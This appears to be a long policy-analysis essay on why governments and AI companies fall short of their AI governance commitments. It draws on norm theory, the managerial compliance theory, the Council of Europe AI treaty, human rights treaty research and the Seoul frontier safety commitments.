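Finnemore and Sikkink suggest looking for norms in the excuses governments make, because a government that sees nothing to justify will not make any. When the United States explained why it needed land mines in Korea, it was acknowledging that other people thought mines were wrong.

By this test, some AI norms still have force in Europe. When the EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems in 2026, it cited missing technical standards and set new dates. By contrast, when the Trump administration's commerce secretary renamed the American institute, he attacked the norm itself instead of making excuses.

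This is consistent with the view of Risse and Börzel, who recognise that some states have enough standing to promote a "counter-discourse". The United States did so after the September 2001 attacks, when it argued, successfully for a while, that the ban on torture did not apply everywhere.

Acculturation can also work in reverse. Governments that adopted the word "safety" because their peers were using it could drop it for the same reason. The British and American institutes and the international network all dropped it from their names in 2025. If most of these governments had been persuaded that catastrophic risks were the main issue, more of them would probably have resisted. Perhaps they thought changing the name was worth it to keep the Americans involved.

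The testing continued, and in the United States it expanded. This is nearly the opposite of decoupling, because the practice outlasted the language that had justified it. The American government probably kept testing because it wants to know how AI models could help hackers and weapons-makers, whatever it thinks about safety as a cause. That motive may make the testing more likely to last, but it also makes the testing poor evidence that norms change what governments do.

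Another norm may have been spreading all along, that a modern government should promote AI and make sure its country isn't left behind. The New Delhi text, which was mostly about access and growth, drew far more endorsements than the Bletchley Declaration. Natorski finds that international texts commonly describe AI as inevitable and as the start of a new era. A government that believes this will feel it has to hurry.

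It is hard to tell whether such a government is following a norm or its own interests, since most governments want economic growth anyway. The clearest sign of a norm would be spending that makes little sense in local conditions. Meyer and colleagues mention the national airlines that poor countries kept going with heavy subsidies. Some of today's national AI models may prove similar, though it is too early to say which.

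### How long norms take

A defender of the norms explanation can fairly reply that the OECD principles are only seven years old. Women's suffrage took 82 years to reach its tipping point. Data privacy is a closer comparison, because the OECD adopted non-binding guidelines on it in 1980. Seven years later, an observer could easily have concluded that the guidelines had failed. It took 25 to 30 years for a third of the world's countries to pass data privacy laws, and more than 160 countries have one now. But countries also had a commercial reason to legislate, because from the 1990s the EU restricted transfers of personal data to those without adequate protection.

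Some norms have spread much faster. The international campaign against land mines began in 1992. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and over 120 had signed the treaty by the end of that year. Petrova, a political scientist, compares this campaign with the one that led to a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China opposed both bans, and she argues that new norms can spread because great powers oppose them.

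This might encourage governments that want to promote AI safety without the United States, but the comparison with mines has limits. A country with a small army makes its own citizens safer by giving up its mines, whereas very little would change if every country without a leading AI company renounced dangerous models. The United States and China are critical states for frontier AI in a way that no single country was for mines.

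A norm's subject also seems to affect how fast it spreads. Finnemore and Sikkink report that clear, specific norms are thought to do better than complex ones. The same is thought of norms against bodily harm to innocent people, particularly when the link between cause and harm is short. Campaigners against landmines had a simple rule and photographs of maimed children. "Robustness" is a more complicated demand, and the worst harms feared from frontier AI have not happened.

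Labelling AI-generated content is closer to the kind of norm that spreads fast, because the rule is simple and deepfakes have victims whom anyone can recognise. China, South Korea and India all introduced labelling requirements between September 2025 and February 2026, and the EU's began to apply later in 2026. Labelling fits the OECD's transparency principle, so this may be the start of a cascade. But the four governments may also have adopted similar rules independently because they faced the same problem.

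Even an established norm can weaken when circumstances change. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the mine ban treaty. They had come to think they might need mines to defend themselves. A government that felt it was losing an AI race could reason the same way.

Agreement on AI is also harder because the technology keeps changing. The OECD's 2019 definition of AI did not mention content as an output, but less than four years later content was the main output of the world's best-known AI systems. If binding AI laws spread at the pace of privacy laws, a third of the world's countries would have them some time in the 2040s.

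## Do governments fall short because they lack the means?

A government may sign AI principles because it sincerely wants to regulate AI, but have nobody on its staff who knows how. It would need trained officials, money and a regulator with legal powers. Another decade of watching other governments would not help it much.

Lawyers have long explained broken treaties by a lack of means. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that states generally try to keep their promises, and that those that fall short have seldom decided to cheat. Their view became known as the managerial theory of compliance because it treats a broken promise as a problem to manage with clearer rules, advice and money rather than an offence to punish. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied that states often keep treaties because the treaties require so little.

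Chayes and Chayes took it as a working assumption that states try to comply with treaties. They thought nobody could prove this, because there is no sensible way to add up a state's conduct. Iraq, for example, had always respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, but it had invaded Iran and Kuwait. They looked for reasons other than bad faith why states break treaties, and settled on ambiguous wording, limited capacity and the time that large changes take.

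### Vague texts, weak states and slow change

Negotiators who cannot agree often choose a phrase that each side can read in its own way, and governments then keep to the letter of it. World trade rules banned import quotas, for example, so when American steelmakers wanted protection from Japanese competition, the Nixon administration's lawyers devised an arrangement in which Japanese producers "volunteered" to limit their sales. AI texts are also full of flexible wording, such as the five uses of "as appropriate" in the OECD's recommendations, but it is a weaker excuse for the governments that chose to include it.

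Chayes and Chayes compare a ban on testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere with a treaty to cut sulphur dioxide emissions. Any state, however poor, can refrain from testing. Cutting sulphur dioxide is much harder because power stations and drivers produce it, so the government has to pass a law, write detailed regulations and enforce them. Most of the OECD's values-based principles are like the sulphur treaty because they concern what companies do. UNESCO's clause against mass surveillance is more like the test ban, since a government doesn't need AI experts to stop watching its citizens. Incapacity is therefore a poor excuse for breaking that clause.

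The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is good evidence for the theory. Four years after governments signed it, only about half of its members had fully met its requirement to report their consumption of these chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries, and a group of experts concluded that these countries lacked the knowledge to collect the data. The members responded with technical and financial help, and reporting later became almost universal.

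The ozone treaties also show that governments can strengthen a weak promise over time. The first treaty, in 1985, required little more than cooperation on research and policy. Two years later governments agreed to halve their consumption of the main chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to stop using them by then. Chayes and Chayes describe this as a common way to bring in states that cannot do much at first. The AI summits have done the opposite, going from a few specific duties on frontier safety at Bletchley and Seoul to none in Paris and New Delhi.

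Chayes and Chayes call their three explanations "defenses", as in a courtroom, and a state can rely on them only if it has acted in good faith. They also accept that some governments sign human rights agreements to appease critics, with little intention of carrying them out.

### What happened with other treaties

*Mind the Gap* (Cole, 2015) tested whether inability, as well as unwillingness, explains why countries break the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that covers matters such as free speech, fair trials and torture. Cole used two-stage regressions. Typically, the first stage estimates which countries commit to a treaty, and the second adjusts for this when comparing their conduct, so that the result does not just reflect who chose to join.

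Bureaucratic capacity stood out, as countries with more effective bureaucracies complied better, including with the rules that protect people from physical abuse. Capacity can matter even though it takes no expertise to refrain from torture, because a president can forbid torture and still have no means of finding out what the police do in a distant town. The finding supports the managerial theory but doesn't settle the matter, since countries with good civil services may also differ from others in ways that a regression misses.

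*Domestic Capacity and the Implementation Gap in Regional Trade Agreements* makes a similar argument about trade, where many agreements promise far more than they deliver. It attributes the gap to weak rule of law and poor infrastructure.

The managerial theory is much worse at explaining compliance with the Gothenburg Protocol, a 1999 air pollution agreement mostly among European countries. Its targets were clear and governments had enough time to meet them. Some missed them anyway, and greater capacity did not make a government more likely to comply.

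More time does not always help either. *Justice Lost* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2007) examined whether repressive governments just need longer before human rights treaties influence them. The worst abusers mostly failed to improve, even many years after committing to the treaties.

These results are easier to reconcile if capacity matters only when a government also wants to act. Anaya Muñoz and Murdie, in *The Will and the Way*, tested this idea on human rights data from 1985 to 2013 and found that capacity and willingness jointly improved compliance. Haglund (2020), in *Amplified Regional Court Deterrence*, likewise found that the two complement each other when governments respond to adverse judgments from regional human rights courts.

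Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a government carrying out a promise is its willingness multiplied by its capacity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Doubling capacity from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the chance from 36% to 72% if willingness is 0.9, but only from 4% to 8% if willingness is 0.1. Training and money would be well spent on the willing government and largely wasted on the unwilling one. A study of countries that all had adequate capacity, as most of the Gothenburg parties probably did, might find that capacity had no effect.

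It is hard to tell the two governments apart. Anaya Muñoz and Murdie point out in *The will and the way*, a summary of their study for general readers on OpenGlobalRights, that over 70% of countries have ratified at least six of the core human rights treaties, but only about 20% have accepted a similar number of the procedures that let individuals complain or outsiders investigate. They consider accepting those procedures a better sign of willingness than ratifying. None of the AI principles comes with such a procedure, so a government that means what it signs cannot show it this way.

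### What governments say they lack

Governments that have adhered to the OECD principles complain more about the principles' ambiguity than about their own lack of capacity. In the OECD's December 2023 questionnaire, they said their main difficulty was turning broad principles into practical measures, though they also mentioned limited technical knowledge of AI and too few resources for making policy. They asked the OECD for training, workshops and help with drafting policies, and several wanted the principles turned into technical standards that companies could certify against.

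Some governments also wanted a way to monitor and report progress on implementing the principles. This counts slightly against the cheap-talk explanation, because a government that signed without intending to act would be unlikely to ask for more scrutiny.

However, some of the results are based on few answers. Of the 46 adherents, 17 answered the question on the main opportunities from generative AI, and only 7 answered the one on its main risks. The OECD reports that "most Adherents" saw cyber-attacks and disinformation as the main risks, which could mean as few as four governments. It did not say how many governments reported difficulties.

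The respondents were delegates to the OECD's working group on AI, mostly officials responsible for AI policy. They are well placed to know about staff shortages, but they would be unlikely to tell an international organisation that their minister had lost interest, so such a survey will tend to find a lack of capacity and miss a lack of political will.

Academic researchers have made a similar diagnosis. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, collected 100 documents and websites and found principles from 29 countries, but measures for applying them from only 14. Their count is rough (the list of countries includes both Amsterdam and the Netherlands). They put the gap down partly to a lack of effective tools and practical training. But a shortage of tools can't have been the whole problem, because software was the most common type of measure they found,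 at 28 out of 121, compared with 20 laws and regulations.

### Shortages in poorer countries

The shortages are more basic in poorer countries. UNESCO's readiness assessments found that Indonesia spends 0.2% of its GDP on research and development and will need nine million more technology workers by 2030. In Kenya, internet access reaches 44% of people in towns but 17% in the countryside, and most of the country's nine data centres are in Nairobi. Only 15% of South Africans have basic computer skills, compared with a global average of about 44%.

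These figures help explain why a country makes little use of AI in science, which was UNESCO's subject, but they explain less well why it lacks rules on AI. Poor rural internet does not stop Kenya's parliament from banning social scoring. Skills matter more, because a regulator has to hire people who can examine an AI system. About 5% of South Africans, or roughly three million people, have advanced computer skills, not far below the global average of 7.5%. A regulator might need only a few dozen such people, though it would have to compete with the salaries banks pay.

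UNDP's July 2026 report on assessments in 26 countries is more relevant to governing AI. UNDP found that AI was reaching public bodies through purchases, suppliers' platforms and infrastructure projects, often before officials were ready to oversee it. According to a summary in the American magazine Black Engineer, the main risk was that countries would adopt AI before they had the mandates, safeguards and skills to manage it, rather than fail to adopt it. UNDP does not present the 26 countries as a representative sample. It assessed them partly because their governments had asked, so those governments may be more willing than most.

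A companion report, UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), drew on work in eleven countries and territories and found that officials were making many of the most important AI decisions in procurement offices and supplier contracts, without clear guidance on who should approve what. This makes the capacity problem look more manageable, because a purchasing officer who knew what to ask for could require a supplier's software to give reasons for its decisions. That would put part of the transparency principle into practice without a new law.

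UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend* (2026) argues that a country can have a national AI strategy and good data infrastructure "but still fail to act on either" because the officials in charge lack the knowledge and practical experience. It describes most AI training for governments as shallow. Wilton Park, a British forum for policy discussions, also concludes in *Harnessing and adopting AI* (2026) that institutional readiness is the binding constraint in emerging economies.

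Both organisations probably have a point, but neither is a neutral judge of whether governments are willing. UNDP offers the training it says governments need. It also works in countries at their governments' invitation, so it would find it awkward to report that those governments could regulate AI but don't want to.

### Capable and less capable countries

If governments fell short mainly because they lacked the means, capable governments would have implemented many of the principles they signed and less capable ones few. The table sorts 13 governments by whether they had binding AI rules in force by late 2026 that covered a broad range of companies.

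| | Much implementation | Little implementation |
|---|---|---|
| **High capacity** | European Union, South Korea, China | United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Japan |
| **Lower capacity** | Peru, Kazakhstan, Vietnam | Guatemala, Rwanda, Zimbabwe |

The division by capacity is a judgement based on each country's wealth and the strength of its administration. There is no good measure of a government's ability to regulate AI. UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, publishes an index of readiness for new technologies that includes patents, high-technology exports and bank lending, which help a country use AI but not regulate it. Some placements are debatable. China is not rich per head, but its state is highly capable, and Kazakhstan has better online public services than many wealthier countries.

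Guatemala fits the explanation well. The Joint SDG Fund's *Guatemala advances toward inclusive and responsible use of artificial intelligence* reports that an assessment rated the country "basic" on regulation and ethics because it had no clear rules. The assessment also found that institutions had limited capacity and that responsibility for AI was scattered across government. UNDP's work in Rwanda also showed a need for clearer coordination on AI risks. UNDP has helped Zimbabwe with a national strategy and with training officials to apply it.

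A lack of means is a much weaker explanation for the four rich governments that have implemented little. The United States had the staff and money to carry out President Biden's executive order on AI, and had begun to do so when President Trump revoked it. Britain delayed its AI bill partly to stay aligned with the United States, Canada's bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended, and Japan chose a law without fines. All four have experienced regulators and could have hired the specialists they needed.

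The EU's delay is a better case for the managerial theory, even though the EU is in the "much" cell. It postponed its rules on high-risk systems after the standards bodies missed their deadlines, and even a rich bloc can underestimate how long such work takes. But governments also wanted the delay to reduce the burden on European companies.

Some countries, however, have passed AI laws without waiting until they had the research budgets or skilled workforce of a rich country. Peru passed one in July 2023, a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force. Kazakhstan's president signed one in November 2025, before the country began its UNESCO readiness assessment, and Vietnam's parliament passed one that December. A government can borrow much of a law's text from elsewhere, and lawmakers who want a law can pass it with modest means.

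Limited means seem to explain little about which governments reach the statute rung on the ladder of evidence, but they may explain a good deal about which get beyond it. After passing its law, Peru took more than two years to issue the detailed regulations that banned certain uses and defined which others were high-risk. Chayes and Chayes would expect this kind of delay, because a state has to make technical judgements to turn a statute into a working system of rules. All three laws are also too new to have much of an enforcement record.

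The table makes the explanation look weaker than it is because it includes three poorer countries that are unusual in having legislated, while most poorer countries have no AI law. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* notes that only a limited number of countries worldwide have comprehensive rules. A random sample would probably show that richer countries legislate more often, partly because the EU gave even its smallest members an AI law they didn't have to write themselves. But many poorer countries also have less AI to regulate and more urgent problems, so that pattern would not prove that they wanted a law and were unable to produce one.

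### Expertise on frontier AI

Rich governments can more plausibly say they lack the means when it comes to frontier AI. To find out whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, a government needs people who understand both biology and AI models, and many of the best-qualified people work for AI companies at salaries no civil service can match. The methods for testing models are also immature. One government told the OECD that officials needed to do more to find out whether the principles could deal with the risks of frontier systems, and that officials would need new standards and ways of checking models.

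Even governments with money and a strong motive can fail to control a technology. Chayes and Chayes give the example of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, which bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany even though both governments had export controls and badly wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

Britain has succeeded in recruiting experts for its AI Security Institute, which suggests that money can solve much of the staffing problem. The American centre has far less money even though the United States is much richer, so its lack of means is largely its own government's choice.

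The British institute has expert testers but still has no legal right to see the models. Legal powers are part of a government's capacity, but a government with a parliamentary majority can legislate to give itself those powers. Ministers who leave a regulator without powers can't reasonably blame its weakness for their failure to keep a promise.

UNDP expects, however, that many countries will never build a frontier model. It would make little sense for Rwanda or Guatemala, for example, to set up a laboratory to test American and Chinese systems. Such countries would do better to rely on the results of a few well-funded institutes, if those institutes publish them. The American centre no longer does.

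### When incapacity is an excuse

A government that does not want to act has good reason to blame a lack of means, since this sounds better than admitting indifference and may attract aid. Discussing Mexico's poor human rights record, Anaya argues in *Bringing willingness back in* that researchers who look at state capacity should also consider willingness.

To test the excuse that governments lack the means, we can check whether they do the things that need few resources. Most governments in the OECD's survey fail this test, since they pay for AI projects but publish no register of their own algorithms. Compiling a register takes some effort, because ministries may not know everything their agencies have bought, but it costs far less than most of the projects.

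Another test is to offer help and see what changes. The ozone treaty's members did this, and most of the countries that had failed to report began to do so. Researchers could run a similar test for AI by comparing countries a few years after they received training or a readiness assessment with similar countries still on the waiting list. If the two groups had equally few regulators and equally few enforced rules, a lack of training was probably not what held them back.

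## Does making a promise legally binding close the gap?

A government that has signed a non-binding text can claim for years that it lacks the means to act, because nobody has the right to insist that it does. A treaty might change that. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened the first international treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. More than two years later, the treaty had still not entered into force.

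### Signing and ratifying

Governments join a treaty like this in two steps. They first sign it to signal that they intend to join. Under the general law of treaties, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it takes on the treaty's duties only when it ratifies, usually after its parliament has agreed. The OECD principles and the Bletchley Declaration have no ratification step.

The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* binds no signatory until five have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council. It enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January 2027, for example, the treaty would enter into force on 1 May.

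The table follows the Dutch government's register for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, as it stood in October 2026.

| Signed | Signatories | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, European Union, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom, United States | European Union, 15 May 2026 |
| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro | No |
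| 11 February 2025 | Canada, Japan | No |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein | No |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland | No |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine | No |
| 2 September 2025 | Uruguay | No |
| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina | No |
| 27 January 2026 | Armenia | No |
| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia | No |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania | No |

The EU signed on behalf of its 27 countries, and none of them has signed separately. Because the EU is not a member of the Council, the treaty needs four more ratifications, including three from Council members. Fifteen of the 19 Council members outside the EU have signed, more than enough to provide those three.

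### What ratifying would require

The duties largely overlap with the OECD's values-based principles. Parties must have measures in place on transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. If an AI system could significantly affect people's human rights, they must get enough information to contest its decisions and have somewhere to complain.

Whether this would help the rejected loan applicant depends partly on who owns the bank. Parties must apply the treaty to public bodies and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, they can either apply the treaty's main chapters or deal with the risks through "other appropriate measures", and they must declare which when they sign or ratify. According to an explanatory report from the Council of Europe (2024), these measures can be voluntary.

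When it signed, Norway declared that it would apply the main chapters to companies. The EU will do so through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures. Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada have not yet declared a choice.

The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law. It does cover ordinary policing. Research on systems not yet available for use is exempt unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. The research exemption matters for frontier AI because a company may work on a powerful model for months before releasing it.

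The treaty also requires less change than its legal form suggests. According to the explanatory report, it is not meant to create new human rights. Parties must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so existing laws can be enough, and non-binding guidance may also count. A country with good data protection and equality laws might have to change little.

The treaty's enforcement is light. Each party must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations, but governments settle their disputes by negotiation and no court can fine them. A party can leave on little more than three months' notice.

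### Why have so few signatories ratified?

Slow ratification is common and does not by itself show bad faith. The Council's treaty on cybercrime also needed five ratifications, three of them from members. It opened for signature in November 2001 and entered into force 31 months later, in July 2004. The AI treaty would take about as long if four more signatories ratified in December 2026. Britain took nearly ten years to ratify the cybercrime treaty and now routinely cooperates under it.

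Even the EU needed 20 months, although it had passed the AI Act before signing. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU risked less than most signatories because it was mainly promising to keep a law it already had.

Other countries may be waiting until their own laws are ready. Switzerland's government decided in February 2025 to ratify, but asked officials to draft the necessary legal changes first, by the end of 2026. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are closely tied to the EU's single market and expect to adopt its AI Act, so it would make sense for them to finish that first. A government that delays for this reason may be taking the treaty more seriously than one that ratifies at once and changes nothing.

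The requirement for independent oversight could also delay ratification. Hersey (2024), in *First legally binding international AI convention faces uphill struggle as hype cools*, reported that no state had yet told the Council how it would provide this oversight, and predicted that ratification would take a long time. The treaty had not opened for signature by then, so the lack of plans was weak evidence, but the prediction has held up well.

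Britain's delay is harder to excuse, because its government can normally ratify a treaty once it has laid the text before Parliament for 21 sitting days and neither House has objected. In February 2026, Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked ministers when they would ratify the AI treaty, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026). He asked again in June, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, and reminded them of their statement that "existing laws and measures will be enhanced" after ratification. That commitment may explain the delay, since ministers have also kept putting off an AI bill.

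### What happened with human rights treaties

One ratification is far too little to show whether the AI treaty works, but human rights treaties have a much longer record. Under both, governments promise to treat their own people in certain ways, and other governments rarely punish them for breaking that promise.

*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway, is the best-known study and one of the most discouraging. It compared 166 countries over nearly 40 years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's place in politics. For torture, Hathaway graded each country from 1 to 5 using the US State Department's annual reports. Countries that had ratified a treaty generally had better records than those that had not. But once she allowed for other influences, such as wealth, war and democracy, ratification was often associated with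 no improvement, and sometimes with a worse record than expected.

Hathaway suggested that ratifying a treaty may earn a government praise and so relieve the pressure to change. Full democracies were an exception, since those that had ratified tended to have better records than those that had not. Her figures cannot show that a treaty made anyone's conduct worse, because a government might ratify when its record is attracting criticism.

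Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui found a similar result for government repression from 1976 to 1999 in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005). Ratifying human rights treaties did not reduce repression and was sometimes associated with more of it. However, governments behaved better in countries whose citizens had more links to international campaign groups. They called this the "paradox of empty promises", because governments that ratify only for show still give campaigners a commitment to use against them, as in the spiral model. Countries with many such links may have been freer to begin with, which would weaken the evidence that campaigners made the difference.

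In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons argued that a treaty can put a subject on the national agenda, give people grounds to sue, and encourage them to organise. She expected this to matter most in countries between stable democracy and dictatorship, where people have both something to gain and some chance of success. Her results for torture fit that pattern. Ratification was associated with less torture in partly or newly democratic countries, but she found no such improvement across all countries taken together.

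Later researchers have tried harder to account for which governments choose to ratify. Lupu estimated each country's preferences from its record of joining treaties, then compared countries with similar preferences. He found that the UN convention on discrimination against women improved women's rights, but found no significant effect for the torture convention or the covenant on civil and political rights. In another paper, *Best Evidence* (2013), he found that independent courts could make the covenant effective at protecting freedoms such as speech and religion, but not at preventing torture or killings by the state. He attributed the difference to evidence, because it is easy to prove that a newspaper was banned but often impossible to prove that a prisoner was beaten in a cell.

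Christopher Fariss challenged the data behind much of this work. In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), he argued that monitors had become stricter, looking in more places and counting more acts as abuse. A country could therefore improve and still get the same score. When Fariss corrected for this, he found that countries that had ratified the torture convention had better records, the opposite of what earlier studies had found. Other scholars dispute how much standards changed, and a better record among ratifiers does not prove that ratifying caused it.

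Together, these studies suggest that a treaty can help where people are free to organise, courts are independent and evidence is available. They give little support to the idea that ratification improves conduct everywhere.

### How far this applies to AI

The narrower claim probably carries over to governments' own use of AI. Somebody who loses a welfare payment because of faulty software knows about the loss and has a reason to sue. Dutch campaigners used an older human rights treaty to stop their government's fraud detection system. But they had to know the system existed, and most governments in the OECD's survey publish no register of their algorithms. If Lupu is right about evidence, a treaty will have the least effect on systems that governments keep secret.

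The human rights findings carry over much less well to frontier safety. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon has no victim until somebody uses it, so nobody can complain beforehand. Most of the evidence is also inside companies. And a government that holds back its AI companies might give rival countries an advantage, whereas one that stops torturing prisoners does not. The human rights studies may therefore make treaties on frontier AI look more promising than they are.

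None of the studies shows how large an effect to expect. Researchers who study torture have decades of yearly, if flawed, scores for most countries, but nobody has comparable scores for how governments use AI.

### What legal form would add

If governments can sign promises without consequence, a treaty helps only by making those promises harder to ignore or abandon. The Council's treaty makes both somewhat harder. Its members must report regularly, which the Seoul texts never required, and must give formal public notice to leave. The conference could make the reports uncomfortable by asking for detail, but early members will write the reporting rules. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, points out that strict disclosure rules could also deter governments that have not yet ratified.

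The separate step of ratification is useful in itself. Currently, 20 countries have signed the treaty without ratifying it. If some of them ratify it and pass laws while others leave it unratified for a decade, their choices will reveal more about their intentions than 193 governments' silence at UNESCO did.

Under the norms explanation, making a promise legally binding helps mainly by giving critics something firmer to quote. In some countries, such as the Netherlands, a sufficiently precise treaty clause can become part of the law that judges apply. In Britain it cannot until Parliament legislates, though judges may still consider a treaty when a statute is unclear. Most of the AI treaty's clauses are too general to win a case on their own. Hoxtell expects judges to use them to interpret rights that people already have, a smaller but realistic effect.

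Governments that lack the means to keep their promises might gain the most from a binding treaty. Each party must have an independent body to oversee compliance, with "the necessary powers, expertise and resources". An official who asks the finance ministry for staff can then cite a legal duty instead of a principle. The Council has also developed a method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, and in June 2025 it trained about 100 people from 30 countries to use it. But any government can use the method without signing the treaty, so this help does not depend on the treaty being binding.

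A state with a duty to fund an oversight body can still set up a weak one. Hoxtell suspects that smaller states will struggle to afford an effective body and that some larger states will do the minimum.

### Are binding promises weaker promises?

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal judged how "hard" an agreement is by whether it creates legal obligations, how precise these are, and whether a third party has the power to interpret and enforce them. Hard law makes promises more believable, but it takes longer to negotiate and limits governments' freedom to act more, especially when they cannot foresee what a promise will require. Governments may respond by staying out or by weakening the text. Abbott and Snidal therefore thought soft law was often the better choice.

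The negotiations over the AI treaty largely fit this argument. According to Hoxtell, who interviewed people about the talks, the United States would accept binding rules only for the public sector. PACE, the Council's parliamentary assembly, wanted private companies covered, and the European Commission wanted the treaty to apply to them unless a government opted out. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and Britain, insisted that the treaty apply to companies only if a government opted in. The Americans mostly got their way. Hoxtell slightly overstates the result by describing private companies as excluded. Every party must still address the risks companies create, though it can do so with voluntary measures.

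On national security, the United States asked for more than the EU did. Its negotiators wanted the treaty to cover the subject, partly so that governments that abuse human rights could not join without accepting limits on surveillance. The EU's members had just kept national security out of the AI Act, and the Commission had no mandate to include it in the treaty.

Governments accepted weaker wording in the binding treaty than in UNESCO's non-binding recommendation. The recommendation states flatly that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. Under the treaty, each party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses it considers incompatible with human rights. A government could comply by considering a ban and deciding against it. The treaty also has about a tenth as many signatories as UNESCO had members.

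The treaty is hard law on only the first of Abbott and Snidal's measures. It creates legal obligations, but they are vague, and no outside body can enforce them. It is therefore a poor test of what a precise treaty enforced by a court would achieve.

The EU's AI Act shows that law can be both binding and demanding. But EU countries had already agreed to pass laws by majority vote and to obey a common court, and most of the world has no such agreement. Even the EU postponed some of the Act's most demanding rules.

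### When the government changes

Explanations based on cheap talk, slow norms and a lack of means all overlook that the people in charge of a country often change. A government may sign a text sincerely and have the staff to carry it out, then lose an election to people who never agreed with it.

President Biden's administration, for example, signed the Council's treaty on 5 September 2024, two months before the presidential election. Hoxtell reports that its negotiators had kept to what existing American law allowed, and Biden's executive order on AI already applied mainly to federal agencies. The administration was promising other countries roughly what it was already doing at home, so the signature was sincere but required little change. President Trump revoked the order within five months of the signature, and Hoxtell considers it "highly unlikely" that the United States will ratify the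 treaty under him.

Trump has not formally withdrawn the signature from the AI treaty, according to the register. Presidents have renounced their predecessors' signatures before. George W. Bush's administration told the United Nations in 2002 that it would not join the International Criminal Court, whose treaty Bill Clinton had signed, and Trump did the same with a treaty on the arms trade in 2019. He may see no need to renounce the AI treaty, because a signature without ratification constrains him so little.

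The American constitution makes the problem worse than elsewhere. A president can sign a treaty alone but normally needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify it, so a signed treaty can go unratified for years, through several presidencies. In Britain, a prime minister with a majority could usually ratify within months of signing.

If changes of government are to blame, a country should make progress on its promises until the election and then stop or go backwards, whereas a government that never meant what it signed should make little progress at any time. The fate of Biden's executive order fits the first pattern fairly well.

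A change of government does not explain other cases well. Britain's Labour government signed the Council of Europe's treaty and was still in power two years later without having ratified it. Norway has not ratified it either, though it has had the same prime minister since 2021. In Japan, the Liberal Democratic Party has led the government almost continuously since the country endorsed the OECD principles, yet it chose an AI law without fines. Trump's first administration accepted those principles in 2019, so his second cannot blame another president for them.

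New governments sometimes keep the policies they inherit. Trump's officials kept the requirement for federal agencies to test high-impact AI, and they signed testing agreements with more companies than Biden's had. Changes of government seem to matter most when the parties disagree about a policy and the old government never wrote it into statute.

Ratification would slow a new government down only if leaving took a long time. Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but its waiting periods delayed the exit until November 2020, and Biden rejoined three months later. If a new president gave notice under the AI treaty on Inauguration Day, 20 January, the United States would be out by 1 May. An ordinary domestic law would be harder to undo because Congress would have to vote to repeal it.

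## Have companies kept the safety commitments they made at Seoul?

Most of the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024 have since published the safety policies they promised, but they have been less consistent in upholding their promise to stop work on a model they cannot make safe. A company can change a voluntary safety promise in a day, whereas an American president would need about three months to take the country out of the Council of Europe's AI treaty. The leading AI developers have rewritten their promises several times.

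### What the companies promised

The original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more companies joined later: 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI policy documents. The companies' main duties are:

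- to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025;
- to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without further safeguards, and to make it possible to tell whether a model has crossed one;
- "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds;
- to report publicly on how they are doing all this, unless that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

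The duty to stop has the most depth, because it might require a company to abandon a product it had spent billions on. It covers development as well as release, which matters because thieves could steal a dangerous model that its developer never released.

But the wording gives companies some ways to avoid the commitments. Companies set their own thresholds, and governments never produced the joint thresholds that might have guided them. The commitments apply only to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so a company that has fallen behind could argue that they don't cover its models. Companies may also change their approach to any of the duties if they explain the change publicly.

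Some signatories had already done what they promised. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies before the summit, so the promise to publish a framework required almost no change from them.

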